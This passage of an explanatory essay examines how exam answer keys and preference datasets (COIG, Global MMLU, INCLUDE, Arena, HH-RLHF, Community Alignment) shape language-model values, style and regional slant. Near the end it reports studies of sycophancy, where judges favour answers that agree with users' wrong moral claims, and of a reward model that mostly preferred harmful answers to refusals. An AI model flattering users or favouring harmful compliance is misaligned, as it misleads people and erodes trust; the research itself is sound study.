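| Reasoning | Continue patterns, apply definitions, complete analogies and draw conclusions | Sometimes through the examples, rarely through the logic |
| Data | Read tables and charts and calculate from them | Through the choice of statistics, but not the calculation |

These questions differ in what would make the answer key wrong. The key to an arithmetic problem is wrong if the calculation is wrong, regardless of anyone's political views. In Chongqing's sample question on political theory, candidates count how many of five statements about "Chinese-style modernization" are correct. The approved answer is three, and the explanation draws on the report of the Party's 2022 congress. The two incorrect statements are presumably that the main goal is to overtake the West materially and that China should follow a model common to all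 countries. This key would be wrong only if it misstated the Party's position.

Political questions also appear outside the political theory section. Guangdong's 2024 outline, *广东省2024年考试录用公务员笔试大纲*, includes a true-or-false question in the common knowledge section on whether Party leadership determines the success or failure of China's modernization, and the approved answer is "true". A candidate who privately disagrees can still get the mark, because the question tests only whether they know the official view.

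*新疆维吾尔自治区2026年度面向社会公开考试录用公务员公共科目笔试考试大纲* (2026), the outline for Xinjiang's 2026 civil service exam, states that the exam should also guide candidates to become firm believers in Xi Jinping's political thought. The organizers promise to treat all candidates alike and to use material of general relevance, which is close to what American test makers want from a bias review.

The gaokao politics paper has a larger share of questions about values. After the reform that Cantoni and colleagues studied, its syllabus included the rule of law, the proper channels for political participation and the major role of public ownership in the economy. Candidates answer multiple-choice questions and write short responses to passages. In the written responses, they earn marks for applying ideas from the textbooks.

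Even this paper isn't uniform. In 2019, schools began to adopt another set of politics textbooks, which includes a volume on logic and one on law in everyday life. The logic volume covers valid and invalid arguments, and its exercises would have the same answers in any country. The law volume has a unit on marriage and the family, including the duty to support one's parents, where the answers depend on Chinese law.

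## What happens when exam questions become alignment data?

In April 2023, researchers released the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist (COIG), a collection of about 200,000 examples for the supervised fine-tuning of Chinese models. COIG-P, the dataset of preference pairs, followed two years later. Some of COIG's examples are meant to teach values, and the researchers took the starting material for these from ethics textbooks and exams.

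Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Chinese Open Instruction Generalist* why they didn't simply translate English examples. They write that people in Western English-speaking countries often encourage children to move out when they become adults, while many Chinese-speaking communities accept or even encourage grown children continuing to live with their families. A model trained on translated examples could therefore give Chinese users answers that reflect Western norms.

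They built two sets of examples. They picked 50 items by hand from ethics textbooks and exams for values shared across the Chinese-speaking world, then expanded these to about 3,000 with self-instruct, a method in which a language model reads a few existing items and writes new ones. They added 19,470 examples for values specific to users in China, mostly by crawling the web.

They applied three rules when choosing the 50 seed items:

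- An item had to present values widely accepted in the Chinese-speaking world, rather than regional ones.
- It couldn't contain political propaganda, religious beliefs or disputed claims.
- It had to do more than explain a proverb or quotation.

Textbook writers and examiners supplied only 50 of roughly 22,500 value examples. But the researchers note that the variety of model-written examples depends heavily on these seeds, so the examiners' choice of topics probably affects all 3,000 of them.

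One published example is a multiple-choice question about stress at work. The correct answers are to stay optimistic and to rest during holidays. Complaining counts as wrong because, according to the explanation, it makes bad feelings worse. Testing saliva for stress hormones also counts as wrong, supposedly because routine saliva tests can't measure stress, although researchers do measure the hormone cortisol in saliva. Marking complaining as wrong is partly a value judgment, since someone with an abusive manager might do well to complain, and people in a workplace with a strong union might rank it above optimism.

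### Shared belief or official approval?

Zhang, Shi and colleagues chose ethics textbooks and exams because they believed most of this material already reflects common ground between communities, such as China's ethnic groups. This is plausible for some values. Parents in most places want schools to teach honesty and kindness, and a national textbook has to be acceptable to many kinds of families.

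A syllabus can be consistent because it records a belief people share, or because an authority approved one view and left out the others. The textbook could look the same either way. Textbooks can also change beliefs, as Cantoni and colleagues found with China's new politics textbooks, so even real agreement among former students might partly result from what they studied.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to anonymously survey people from different communities and generations about what grown children owe their parents. Similar answers, especially from people who had studied different textbooks, would support the common-ground argument. Zhang, Shi and colleagues report no such survey for either the 50 seeds or their claim about living with parents.

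Their filtering rules don't solve this problem. Removing disputed claims makes the remaining items look like common ground, but the researchers decided what counted as disputed. Excluding propaganda also takes judgment, because Chinese schools teach ethics and politics in one subject, Morality and the Rule of Law. The "Chinese-speaking world" also includes Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, which have their own syllabuses.

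These rules also applied only to the seeds. COIG contains about 63,500 other, ordinary exam questions from school and college entrance exams and the civil-service exam. Politics is one of the six main subjects, but the researchers describe no rule against propaganda or disputed claims for this much larger set. A question about Party policy that they would have rejected as a seed could still enter COIG as general knowledge.

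### How an answer key becomes a preference

COIG gives only one answer for each question, but developers can also use an answer key to make preference pairs. If a multiple-choice question has four options and the key marks one as correct, a developer can pair the correct option with each of the other three to make three preference pairs.

When an exam question has no answer options, a model can write several attempts, and a program can compare each final answer with the answer key. If 6 of 16 attempts match, there are 6 × 10 = 60 possible pairs of a correct attempt and an incorrect one. Nobody has to read the attempts, and the examiner may have written the key before the model existed.

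Developers can also skip the pairs and use the answer key to set the reward. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program typically gives an attempt 1 point if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This method suits maths and much of science. COIG's exam set contains very few questions on maths, physics or chemistry, because their symbols were hard to annotate, so it has little material from the subjects where an answer key depends least on a country or its government.

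An answer key also removes any sign of disagreement. Judges who split 70 to 30 lead a reward model to a modest score gap, but with a key the same answer wins every time. For a gap d, training then minimizes

−ln σ(d)

The loss is about 0.13 when the score gap d is 2 and 0.02 when d is 4. It keeps falling as d grows, so no finite gap minimizes it, and the scores keep moving apart unless something limits the training. If people would split 60 to 40 on whether complaining about work is wrong, the answer key still trains the model as if everyone agreed, as it would for 7 × 8 = 56.

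Using answer keys also affects which questions developers keep. A program can't mark an essay on what grown children owe their parents by comparing it with a short answer, so a developer who needs automatic marking will probably drop the essay question and keep a multiple-choice question about the Civil Code.

### What a model can learn from the key

Most exam questions have one right answer, and a model should learn to give it. The risk is that the model will also give a single answer to questions that don't have one. If asked whether a 26-year-old should leave home, a model trained heavily on answer keys might say yes or no instead of asking about money, health and the family, as a good adviser would.

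An experiment with COIG's exam set shows that a model trained on exam questions picks up at least their format. For *An Empirical Study of Instruction-tuning Large Language Models in Chinese*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Bloom, an open model with 7.1 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets. Training on the exam set raised Bloom's accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions from 4% to 33%, and on psychology questions from 5% to 27%. Much of this gain probably came from learning to name an option at all, which untrained models often failed to do.

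The same training lowered the model's score for following general instructions from 48.2 to 37.0 out of 100, while 49,000 varied examples written by GPT-4 raised it to 58.1. The exam-trained model got much worse at coding and extracting information from text, though it improved at brainstorming. Si and colleagues think models overfit to exam sets because the questions are so similar in form and purpose. ChatGPT did the scoring and tends to mark down short answers, which may explain part of the fall. Adding COIG's value examples to another training set also lowered performance slightly. The researchers didn't test whether either set changed the model's opinions.

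Exams also determine what counts as knowledge. A model can earn points for knowing the dates of a dynasty or the text of a law, but there's no answer key for how to tell your mother that you're moving out. If developers add more exam questions because they are easy to mark, subjects that examiners can test will take up a growing share of training.

An answer key can also make one country the default. A Chinese exam question about supporting one's parents doesn't need to mention that it concerns Chinese law, because every candidate knows this. A model that learns the answer without the country might give it to a Chinese speaker in Singapore, which has a different law on the subject. The same problem arises on a larger scale in English, because a user writing in English could be in Lagos, Delhi or Chicago.

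### Regional slant in exam-based tests

The best measurements of this slant come from question sets that developers use to test models. One of the most common is MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including American history, law and accounting. Developers often translate it to test models in other languages, but the translated versions still include questions about American law.

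For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators label 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. At least three people reviewed each question to decide whether answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The researchers also released improved translations, so the full set covers 42 languages.

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collects 197,243 questions from 1,926 exams in 44 languages. The exams include school exams, professional qualifications and driving tests, all in their original languages.

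| Question set | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Global MMLU | Questions that need cultural, regional or dialect knowledge | 28% |
| Global MMLU | Region labels that name North America or Europe | 84.9% |
| Global MMLU | Culture labels that name Western culture | 86.5% |
| Global MMLU | Questions on Western culture that need knowledge of the United States | 73.9% |
| INCLUDE | Questions from exams on local laws, licences or procedures | 18.8% |
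| INCLUDE | Questions from exams on local culture or history | 16.4% |
| INCLUDE | Questions from other exams where the region may matter | 30.4% |
| INCLUDE | Questions from exams where the region shouldn't matter | 34.4% |

The 28% figure gives every subject equal weight. The share in the whole of MMLU could well be higher, because two of its largest subjects are professional law and Moral Scenarios, which asks whether actions are wrong. Only 2 to 3% of questions in science, technology and maths needed regional or cultural knowledge, compared with 68% in the humanities. The instructions for Moral Scenarios at least specify that the model should apply American moral standards. Annotators also disagreed about the labels more on this subject than on any other.

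The slant can affect how models rank. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on all the labelled questions, then separately on the culturally neutral and culturally sensitive ones. Compared with the full ranking, an average of 3.4 models per language changed rank on the neutral questions, by 3.7 places in total, while 5.7 changed rank on the sensitive questions, by 7.3 places in total. Some of this difference would arise without any cultural effect, because the neutral questions make up 72% of the full set. Their ranking is therefore bound to resemble the full one, and a ranking based on the smaller sensitive set is less stable.

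INCLUDE provides a clearer comparison because some countries have separate exams in their own history and in world history. GPT-4o did better on world history in every language that had both, except Telugu. It was also less accurate on some professional exams. In Persian, it scored 43% on certification exams and over 66% on geography and sociology. Certification exams may be harder, so the history results are better evidence of a regional gap. All these scores come from 2024 models, and current ones would almost certainly do better, but the shares in the table don't depend on the model because they describe the questions.

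Global MMLU and INCLUDE are tests rather than alignment data, but they can still influence training because developers change a model in response to its test scores. Romanou and colleagues note that developers often use such tests to monitor and compare models during pretraining, the first stage of training. Wu and colleagues similarly chose COIG-P's filtering threshold based on the AlignBench scores it produced.

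Suppose 1,400 of a test's 14,000 questions need knowledge of the United States and 14 need knowledge of Nigeria. New training data that teaches the model a tenth of the American answers raises its score by 1 percentage point, while data that teaches it a tenth of the Nigerian answers raises it by 0.01 points, too little to notice. A developer who keeps whatever improves the score will keep the American data, even with no view about which country matters more. Singh and colleagues warn that developers who optimize for translated versions of MMLU may build its cultural slant into their models in this way.

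Replacing MMLU with local exams would reduce the American slant, but it would also bring in each country's official views. Romanou and colleagues point out that a Greek exam and a Persian one might present the same historical figure differently. A model that answers both correctly has learned what examiners in each country accept, which may not be what most people there believe.

### Did exam-taught English shape chatbots?

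Exams may also have influenced how chatbots write, through the people whom developers pay to write and compare answers. In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham posted that the word "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Many Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school. Later that month, Alex Hern wrote in the *Guardian* that "delve" was much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and suggested that African workers had passed it on to ChatGPT. Willison (2024) summarizes the theory, saying that companies often outsource the writing and comparing of answers to countries such as Nigeria, where English skills are excellent and wages are low.

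Olang's *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT* gives the fullest account of the exam itself. It describes the composition paper in Kenya's exam at the end of primary school, which gave pupils 40 minutes to write an essay marked out of 40. Teachers taught pupils to open with a proverb, use as many impressive words as possible, link their paragraphs neatly and finish with a moral. Olang argues that decades of such training produced a formal style that readers now mistake for a chatbot's.

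Olang attributes this resemblance to a shared source, not to Kenyan annotators. He thinks chatbots learned from a vast amount of formal text, while Kenyan schools preserved the formal English of the British Empire. If that were the whole explanation, a model would overuse these words as soon as it had learned to predict text. If Hern is right, the overuse should appear after people have judged the model's answers, and the words should be especially common in the judges' own English.

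Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of Llama 3.2, from before and after the later training stages. Both continued the same 9,853 medical abstracts. The earlier version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the later one used it 51 times. "Underscore" rose from 4 to 125. Researchers had already identified 32 words as typical of chatbots, and the later version used 28 of them more often than the earlier one did. This suggests that formal text alone can't explain the overuse. But the later version had also learned from example answers, so the comparison doesn't show that people's preferences caused the change.

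The evidence on dialect is weaker than it first appears. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) looked for 21 overused words in the International Corpus of English and found no national variety that used them especially often. But most of the national collections contain only about a million words. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) found that "delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words in a much larger collection of news from before ChatGPT spread. At that rate, a million-word sample would contain the phrase once or twice, which is too few times to compare countries.

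In the news collection, the phrase was most common in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, rather than in those of Nigeria or Ghana. Ugwuanyi concludes that the evidence doesn't support Hern's claim. That's a fair objection to treating "delve" as distinctively Nigerian. But Hern compared Nigeria with England and the United States, and Nigerian writers could use the word less than Malaysians and still more than the British. News writing also differs from business English.

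Juzek and Ward also tested whether people like the words that chatbots favor. In their first experiment, 201 participants in India showed no significant overall preference, and they tended to reject abstracts that opened with "delve". For the second, Juzek and Ward showed 400 people from the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, pairs of abstracts of similar length, none containing "delve" or other notorious words. After careless participants were excluded, the rest chose the abstract with more chatbot-favored words 52.4% of the time.

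Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent when each person gave as many as 20. They also fitted a model that accounts for repeated ratings from the same person, and its reported figures imply a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That is wide enough to include an even split, so the preference may not be real.

If it is real, even a preference this small could matter. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a score gap d of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. In theory, preference optimization with a penalty for moving away from the original model multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by

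e^(d/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The odds rise 2.6 times if β is 0.1, and about 120 times if it is 0.02. Actual training may stop well short of this, but judges wouldn't need to love a word for a model to overuse it.

It is also unclear how much African workers judged chatbots' style. Most of InstructGPT's contractors were in the United States or Southeast Asia. The best-known Kenyan contract, which *Time* reported in 2023, was for labeling violent and sexual text to help OpenAI build a safety filter, not for choosing the better-written answer. Ugwuanyi cites interviews with annotators from countries including India, Kenya and Nigeria, who felt that quality rules based on Western norms constrained them. Those rules would tend to remove the annotators' own ways of writing.

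Chatbots don't seem to have learned Nigerian English as a whole. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), linguists report that formal chatbot writing follows standard American English. When they asked for Nigerian English, they got text full of Nigerian Pidgin, which is a different language. The trials were few and informal, but the results fit a model that has picked up a handful of formal words better than one that writes like a Nigerian graduate.

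Juzek and Ward had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so their result can't show that African schooling explains the preference. Anyone skimming an unfamiliar medical abstract might take "underscore" as a sign of quality, wherever they went to school. A better test would be to give the same pairs to people in Nairobi, Manila and Manchester, and record which exams they had prepared for at school.

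## Do datasets from different sources encode different preferences?

Developers often combine several preference datasets to train one model, which makes most sense if the people whose preferences they record want roughly the same things. Two 2025 studies seem to conflict on whether they do. Movva and colleagues found that judges in different datasets often have opposite preferences about habits such as joking or refusing a request. Wang, Lin and colleagues found in *WorldPM* that a reward model trained on votes from a single mathematics forum picked the better answer in general conversation about as well as one trained on votes from a whole network of forums.

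### Finding preferences without guessing them first

Researchers usually choose a trait, such as politeness, and check whether judges favor it, so they miss any trait they didn't think of. Movva and colleagues look for the traits first, in three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's gives a numerical description of how they differ. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from just 32 features, using about four of them for a typical pair. It never sees which answer won.
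2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes the difference in words, such as "uses informal language". Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match its values better than chance would explain.
3. A regression estimates how well each feature predicts the winner.

The regression has this form:

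P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

Here z is how much more strongly A shows the feature than B does, ℓ is the difference in their word counts, and α is a constant. The coefficient β is the feature's effect when both answers are equally long.

The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is an answer's chance of winning when it shows more of the feature than the other answer, minus its chance when it shows less. Because they shuffle the order of the answers, a change of +10 points means that the answer that shows more of the feature wins about 55% of the time.

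They applied the method to seven datasets, including these five:

- Reddit comments from the second version of SHP, in which the winner has at least twice the loser's upvotes
- votes by visitors to Arena
- HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose between a chatbot's answers
- PRISM, in which a demographically diverse group talked to 21 models, often about contested topics
- Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built with annotators in five countries

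| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Approximate share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 | 55% |
| Reddit | A definitive answer | +8 | 54% |
| Reddit | Slang or informal language | +7 | 53.5% |
| Reddit | A joke instead of advice | +3 | 51.5% |
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 59.5% |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 34.5% |
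| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 43% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 43% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 43% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 46% |
| Community Alignment | Traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | +17 | 58.5% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 33% |

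These effects are correlations, and some are uncertain. Only 12 of the 25 features described for Reddit were statistically significant, and the joke effect isn't among the 12 largest. The descriptions are also rough. On Reddit, "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises the win rate by 29 points, while "detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowers it by 10. The researchers treat a description as a starting point and recommend reading the pairs behind it.

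Some evidence suggests that the features capture real reasons. Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in that pair of responses, compared with 33% for features picked at random. But the features still miss much of what annotators wanted, especially in HH-RLHF, where the features achieved only 30% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing.

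The results also say little about exams, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems.

### Where the judges disagree

Each dataset has its own list of features, so the table can't show whether Reddit voters and PRISM participants disagree about the same thing. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model apply one set of descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on Arena but hurt an answer more than any other tested feature in PRISM. Reddit voters favored answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms, but Community Alignment annotators disfavored them.

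The datasets generally fell into two groups, with Reddit and Arena in one and the remaining three in the other. One possible reason is that researchers recruited the judges for those three. Li and colleagues suggest that people in a study may pick the respectable answer over the one they like.

Almost all the Reddit features describe how to answer, such as whether to be blunt, write at length, use slang, or include prices or book recommendations. None of the 25 concerns tradition, religion or politics. Reddit voters surely have views on these subjects, but the method describes a dataset with only 32 features, so it will miss differences that rarely occur, and the researchers used at most 1,000 pairs from each subreddit. Community Alignment produced a feature for traditional choices that respect authority because its creators had asked a model for answers with different values. If the 26-year-old's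 question about leaving home appeared in both datasets, only Community Alignment would be likely to offer a clear choice between independence and deference to one's parents.

### What transfers from one forum to another

Wang and colleagues collected 800,000 pairs each from Quora, Reddit and Stack Exchange, using net votes to label the better answer. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on each set and measured how often it picked the right answer on five benchmarks, where guessing would score 50%.

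| Benchmark | Stack Exchange, all boards | Stack Exchange, maths only | Stack Exchange without maths or Stack Overflow | Reddit | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 62.8% | 62.9% | 62.7% | 55.1% | 60.2% |
| Answers with known solutions | 62.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% | 59.4% | 57.7% |
| RMB | 76.7% | 75.0% | 76.2% | 59.5% | 66.1% |
| RewardBench | 84.4% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 77.0% | 69.0% |
| RM-Bench | 72.5% | 75.0% | 72.3% | 60.7% | 60.9% |

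Training on Stack Exchange votes gave the best results on every benchmark, and the results varied little between parts of the network. The researchers also tested how well each model predicted the choices in the other sources, including HelpSteer2, a small dataset labelled by trained annotators. The Stack Exchange model again generalized best among the forum models. They infer that human preferences transfer across subjects, and that users of one forum reward similar things whatever they are discussing.

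The evidence for transfer between subjects is good. Voters presumably reward proofs that are correct, clear and responsive to the question, and these qualities also matter in a recipe. But the maths board shares a platform, a voting system and fairly strict moderation with the other boards, so the comparison varies the subject while keeping much of the community's culture. Scores fell by up to 17 points when the platform changed too.

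Stanford's warning that votes about cooking are poor predictors of votes about cars doesn't necessarily contradict the results in the table either. Stanford was predicting what another community would upvote, while most of the table's benchmarks test whether a model can recognize a sound answer from a chatbot.

The Reddit model predicted Arena's votes worse than the other models did, with a score of 55.1%, even though Reddit and Arena voters both like jokes. This is probably because jokes matter much less on Arena than refusals and formatting. People on Reddit rarely reply to a question just to refuse it, and few write comments with headings, so Reddit's pairs contain little information about the features that matter most to Arena's voters.

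### More votes help with errors but not with taste

Wang and colleagues then scaled up, training models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. The effect depended on what they were testing:

- When one answer contained a planted error, or was polished but irrelevant, models of every size improved steadily with more data.
- When the questions had known answers, the smallest model failed to improve on any of the six tests, while the largest improved on all of them.
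- When people or GPT-4 had chosen the better answer by their own judgment, more data didn't help a model of any size.

In an earlier study, Rosset and colleagues found that a small model trained on Stack Exchange upvotes ranked some off-topic answers above relevant ones. But Wang and colleagues report accuracy of around 90% on a test with planted errors, including off-topic answers. So a model can apparently learn relevance from votes if it is large enough and trained on enough of them.

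The researchers mainly attribute the failure on matters of taste to style. Early in training, the model judged 82% of pairs correctly when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had, because it relied heavily on length. With more data, it improved on pairs the shorter answer had won without getting worse on the others, and its scores depended less on length. Arena voters and GPT-4 tend to reward long, heavily formatted answers, so a model that comes to favor such answers less can agree with those judges less often, even as it gets better at spotting mistakes.

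To test this, the researchers adjusted for length, lists, headings and bold text. The 72-billion-parameter model then did better than the 7-billion one on Arena votes, so style had been hiding some real improvement. Additional data still didn't help. The researchers suspect that forum voters and the benchmarks' judges differ in more than style, which Movva and colleagues also found with a different method.

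### How both findings can hold

Suppose that judges everywhere care about whether an answer is relevant and accurate, but that forum voters like jokes and hired annotators don't. For two answers to the 26-year-old, the score gap could be

d = 2 · (difference in soundness) + t · (difference in joking)

where t is 0.3 for forum voters and −0.3 for hired annotators. If one answer explains what it costs to rent a flat and the other is about buying a car, the difference in soundness is 1 and neither answer jokes. Both groups then choose the first answer with probability σ(2), or 88%. If both answers are equally sound and only one has a joke, forum voters choose the joke 57% of the time and hired annotators choose it 43% of the time.

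In a benchmark where 90% of the answer pairs differ in soundness and the other 10% differ only in joking, models trained on the two groups' choices would agree on the first 90% and disagree on the rest. The two models could still have similar overall scores.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge to mark which answer in each pair showed a trait more strongly, then compared those marks with people's choices. Both Arena voters and PRISM participants tended to choose answers that were more accurate, confident and detailed. PRISM participants also favored polite language and disfavored casual language, so the two groups again differed in the tone they preferred.

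This study also shows why it matters how researchers measure a preference. Findeis and colleagues define the strength of a preference as

strength = κ · relevance

where κ measures agreement beyond chance, and relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows the trait more. If a trait separates 20% of the pairs and people choose the answer with it 30% of the time, κ is 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4 and the strength is −0.08. On Arena, they give refusals a strength of only −0.05, compared with 0.17 for structured formatting. Movva and colleagues found that refusals had the larger effect. Both can be right, because few pairs contain a refusal, but when one does, voters usually reject it.

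### Who judges the benchmarks?

When Wang and colleagues describe Stack Exchange as having the highest-quality data, "quality" means agreement with particular judges. Arena's visitors were the judges for one of the five benchmarks, and GPT-4 was the main judge for RMB, with people checking its work. Answers to questions with known solutions, including exam-style science questions, were judged against an answer key. RewardBench and RM-Bench rely heavily on planted flaws, known solutions and the builders' view of what is safe. None of the five benchmarks used a representative sample of the public or of any forum's users.

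Stack Exchange's rules discourage vague or off-topic replies, so its voters probably apply standards close to those of the benchmarks. A test of which reply would comfort someone after a breakup might have favored Reddit. Overlap in subject matter isn't the main reason for Stack Exchange's lead. The benchmarks contain plenty of maths and code, but the model trained without the maths board or Stack Overflow did just as well.

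Wang and colleagues used an existing reward model to score the Quora pairs and removed every pair in which the voters' choice scored lower than the other answer. Training on the remaining pairs raised accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4% on RewardBench and from 66.1% to 76.1% on RMB, about level with Stack Exchange. The same filter barely changed the results for Stack Exchange. Quora's questions and answers were therefore good enough to train on, but its voters' choices didn't match the benchmarks.

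The researchers also trained models on pairs that the filter had removed. These models scored only 16 to 20% on RewardBench, so reversing their choices would have made them right 80 to 84% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the removed votes express genuine but opposite preferences, and that developers shouldn't treat them as noise. The votes may well be genuine, but the experiment doesn't show this, because random votes would have produced much the same result. If Quora's users had voted by tossing a coin, the filter would still have picked out all the votes that contradicted the reward model, and training on them would still have taught the opposite of the reward model's preferences.

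### Questions, answers or judges?

Two datasets can differ in who asked the questions, what the answers were like and who chose between the answers. Most comparisons change all three at once, but a few hold at least one of them constant.

MultiPref, a dataset that Findeis and colleagues analyze, has five judgments on each of about 10,000 pairs of answers: two by experts, two by non-experts and one by GPT-4. Since the questions and answers are identical, any systematic difference comes from the judges. All of them preferred longer answers, with a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 for the two sets of expert judgments, 0.37 for both non-expert sets and 0.38 for GPT-4. This was the largest difference between judges for any trait. On Arena the strength was only 0.16, so the preference for longer answers varied more between datasets than between types of judge on the same pairs. However, judges differ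 in more than expertise, and the researchers tested manner and style rather than, say, views on family duty.

Community Alignment gives some evidence that preferences vary with country and politics. Movva and colleagues found that the effect of traditional, cautious advice on annotators' preferences varied significantly by country, and that the effect of cultural or spiritual reflections varied with political views. They kept only English prompts, so they compared only people who had written in English. The annotators also started their own conversations, so people in different countries may have been judging answers to different questions.

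Some preferences differ between individuals rather than between groups. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of lists lowered a response's win rate by 48 points, but the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Using a single score for the whole dataset would mean giving those annotators lists.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers meant to express different values. PRISM's answers differed mainly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the topic, while Community Alignment's differed in what they recommended. This contrast seems more likely to come from how the answers were produced than from the fact that different people wrote the prompts.

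The method of producing answers can even create an apparent preference. The 34-point penalty for mentioning sustainability in Community Alignment probably arose because annotators were rejecting irrelevant answers. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that someone who asked for help building a website got advice on its environmental impact, and someone who asked what to wear to a formal event was advised to rent or buy second-hand. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability when a user has asked about it.

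In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted the examples in three datasets into seven categories of values. Five researchers labelled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF by hand, then trained a classifier that was right about 84% of the time in a later check.

| Text the classifier sorted | Wisdom and knowledge | Information seeking | Justice and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, chosen answers | 33.84% | 31.71% | 1.76% |
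| HH-RLHF, rejected answers | 33.71% | 31.82% | 1.76% |
| WebGPT (question and first answer) | 78.17% | 5.67% | 0.04% |
| Alpaca GPT-4 (instruction and answer) | 66.56% | 26.45% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets underrepresent justice and other civic values. But the figures for chosen and rejected answers in HH-RLHF are almost identical, so they can't reflect what the crowdworkers preferred. The classifier's input included the question as well as the answer, and was limited to the first 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each example. In HH-RLHF, the two versions of a conversation usually differ only in the last reply, which may often have come after that cutoff. The table is better evidence of what people asked about, and few of them asked about rights.

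### Do some judges prefer agreement?

A preference for answers that agree with the user could make a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees even when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI judge to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. They then compared the answer people had preferred with its rival:

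| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Part of this variation comes from the answers, because two equally agreeable answers can't reveal a preference for agreement. Without these ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, so the gap between them disappears. In Community Alignment it won 52% of the time. A single model wrote that dataset's answers, which may explain the many ties but not why people chose almost evenly when the answers differed in agreeableness.

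The datasets differed more when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the AI judge considered wrong. The gap in favor of agreement was 23.4 points in Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment had a 2.3-point gap against agreement. Deciding whether a moral claim is wrong is partly a value judgment, and here one of Google's Gemini models made it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions matter. An Arena visitor picks whichever answer they like, whereas a Community Alignment annotator may be thinking more consciously about values. The content also differs. Claims about the user's own character or abilities appear in 37% of the Community Alignment examples and about 10% of Arena's. Language probably isn't the reason, because the gap in Community Alignment's English examples was only 0.7 points. To separate the other explanations, researchers would need to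 give Arena's pairs to Community Alignment's annotators and Community Alignment's pairs to Arena's visitors.

Agreement isn't always a fault, since people in HH-RLHF and Arena also favored the more agreeable answer, by about 14 points, when the user's factual claim was correct. Reddit voters' taste for criticism doesn't mean that they resist flattery, because a commenter can harshly criticize someone's parents while agreeing with everything the person says about them.

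### What happens when developers mix datasets

Movva and colleagues warn that combining datasets with conflicting preferences may cancel some of them out or change a model in unexpected ways. In the joking example, an equal mix of forum and hired judges would choose the joke 50% of the time, for a score gap of zero. With three forum pairs for every pair from hired annotators, the joke would win

0.75 · 57.4% + 0.25 · 42.6% = 53.7%

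of the time. The larger dataset sets the tone, even if it is larger only because forum votes are cheap.

The conflict may be less serious when the datasets' prompts look different. A reward model reads the prompt as well as the answer, so it could learn that jokes do well under a casual Reddit post and badly in reply to a formal request. The prompts don't help it tell the datasets apart when both contain the same kinds of chatbot requests. Refusals are the hardest case, since both Arena and HH-RLHF contain requests that a cautious model would turn down, and their judges tend to choose opposite answers.

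A fairly small number of preference pairs can change which answers a reward model favours. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena's votes and found that it chose the safe answer only 8.9% of the time on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which voters had most clearly preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. Accuracy on the safety test rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on maths, following instructions or the other skills tested.

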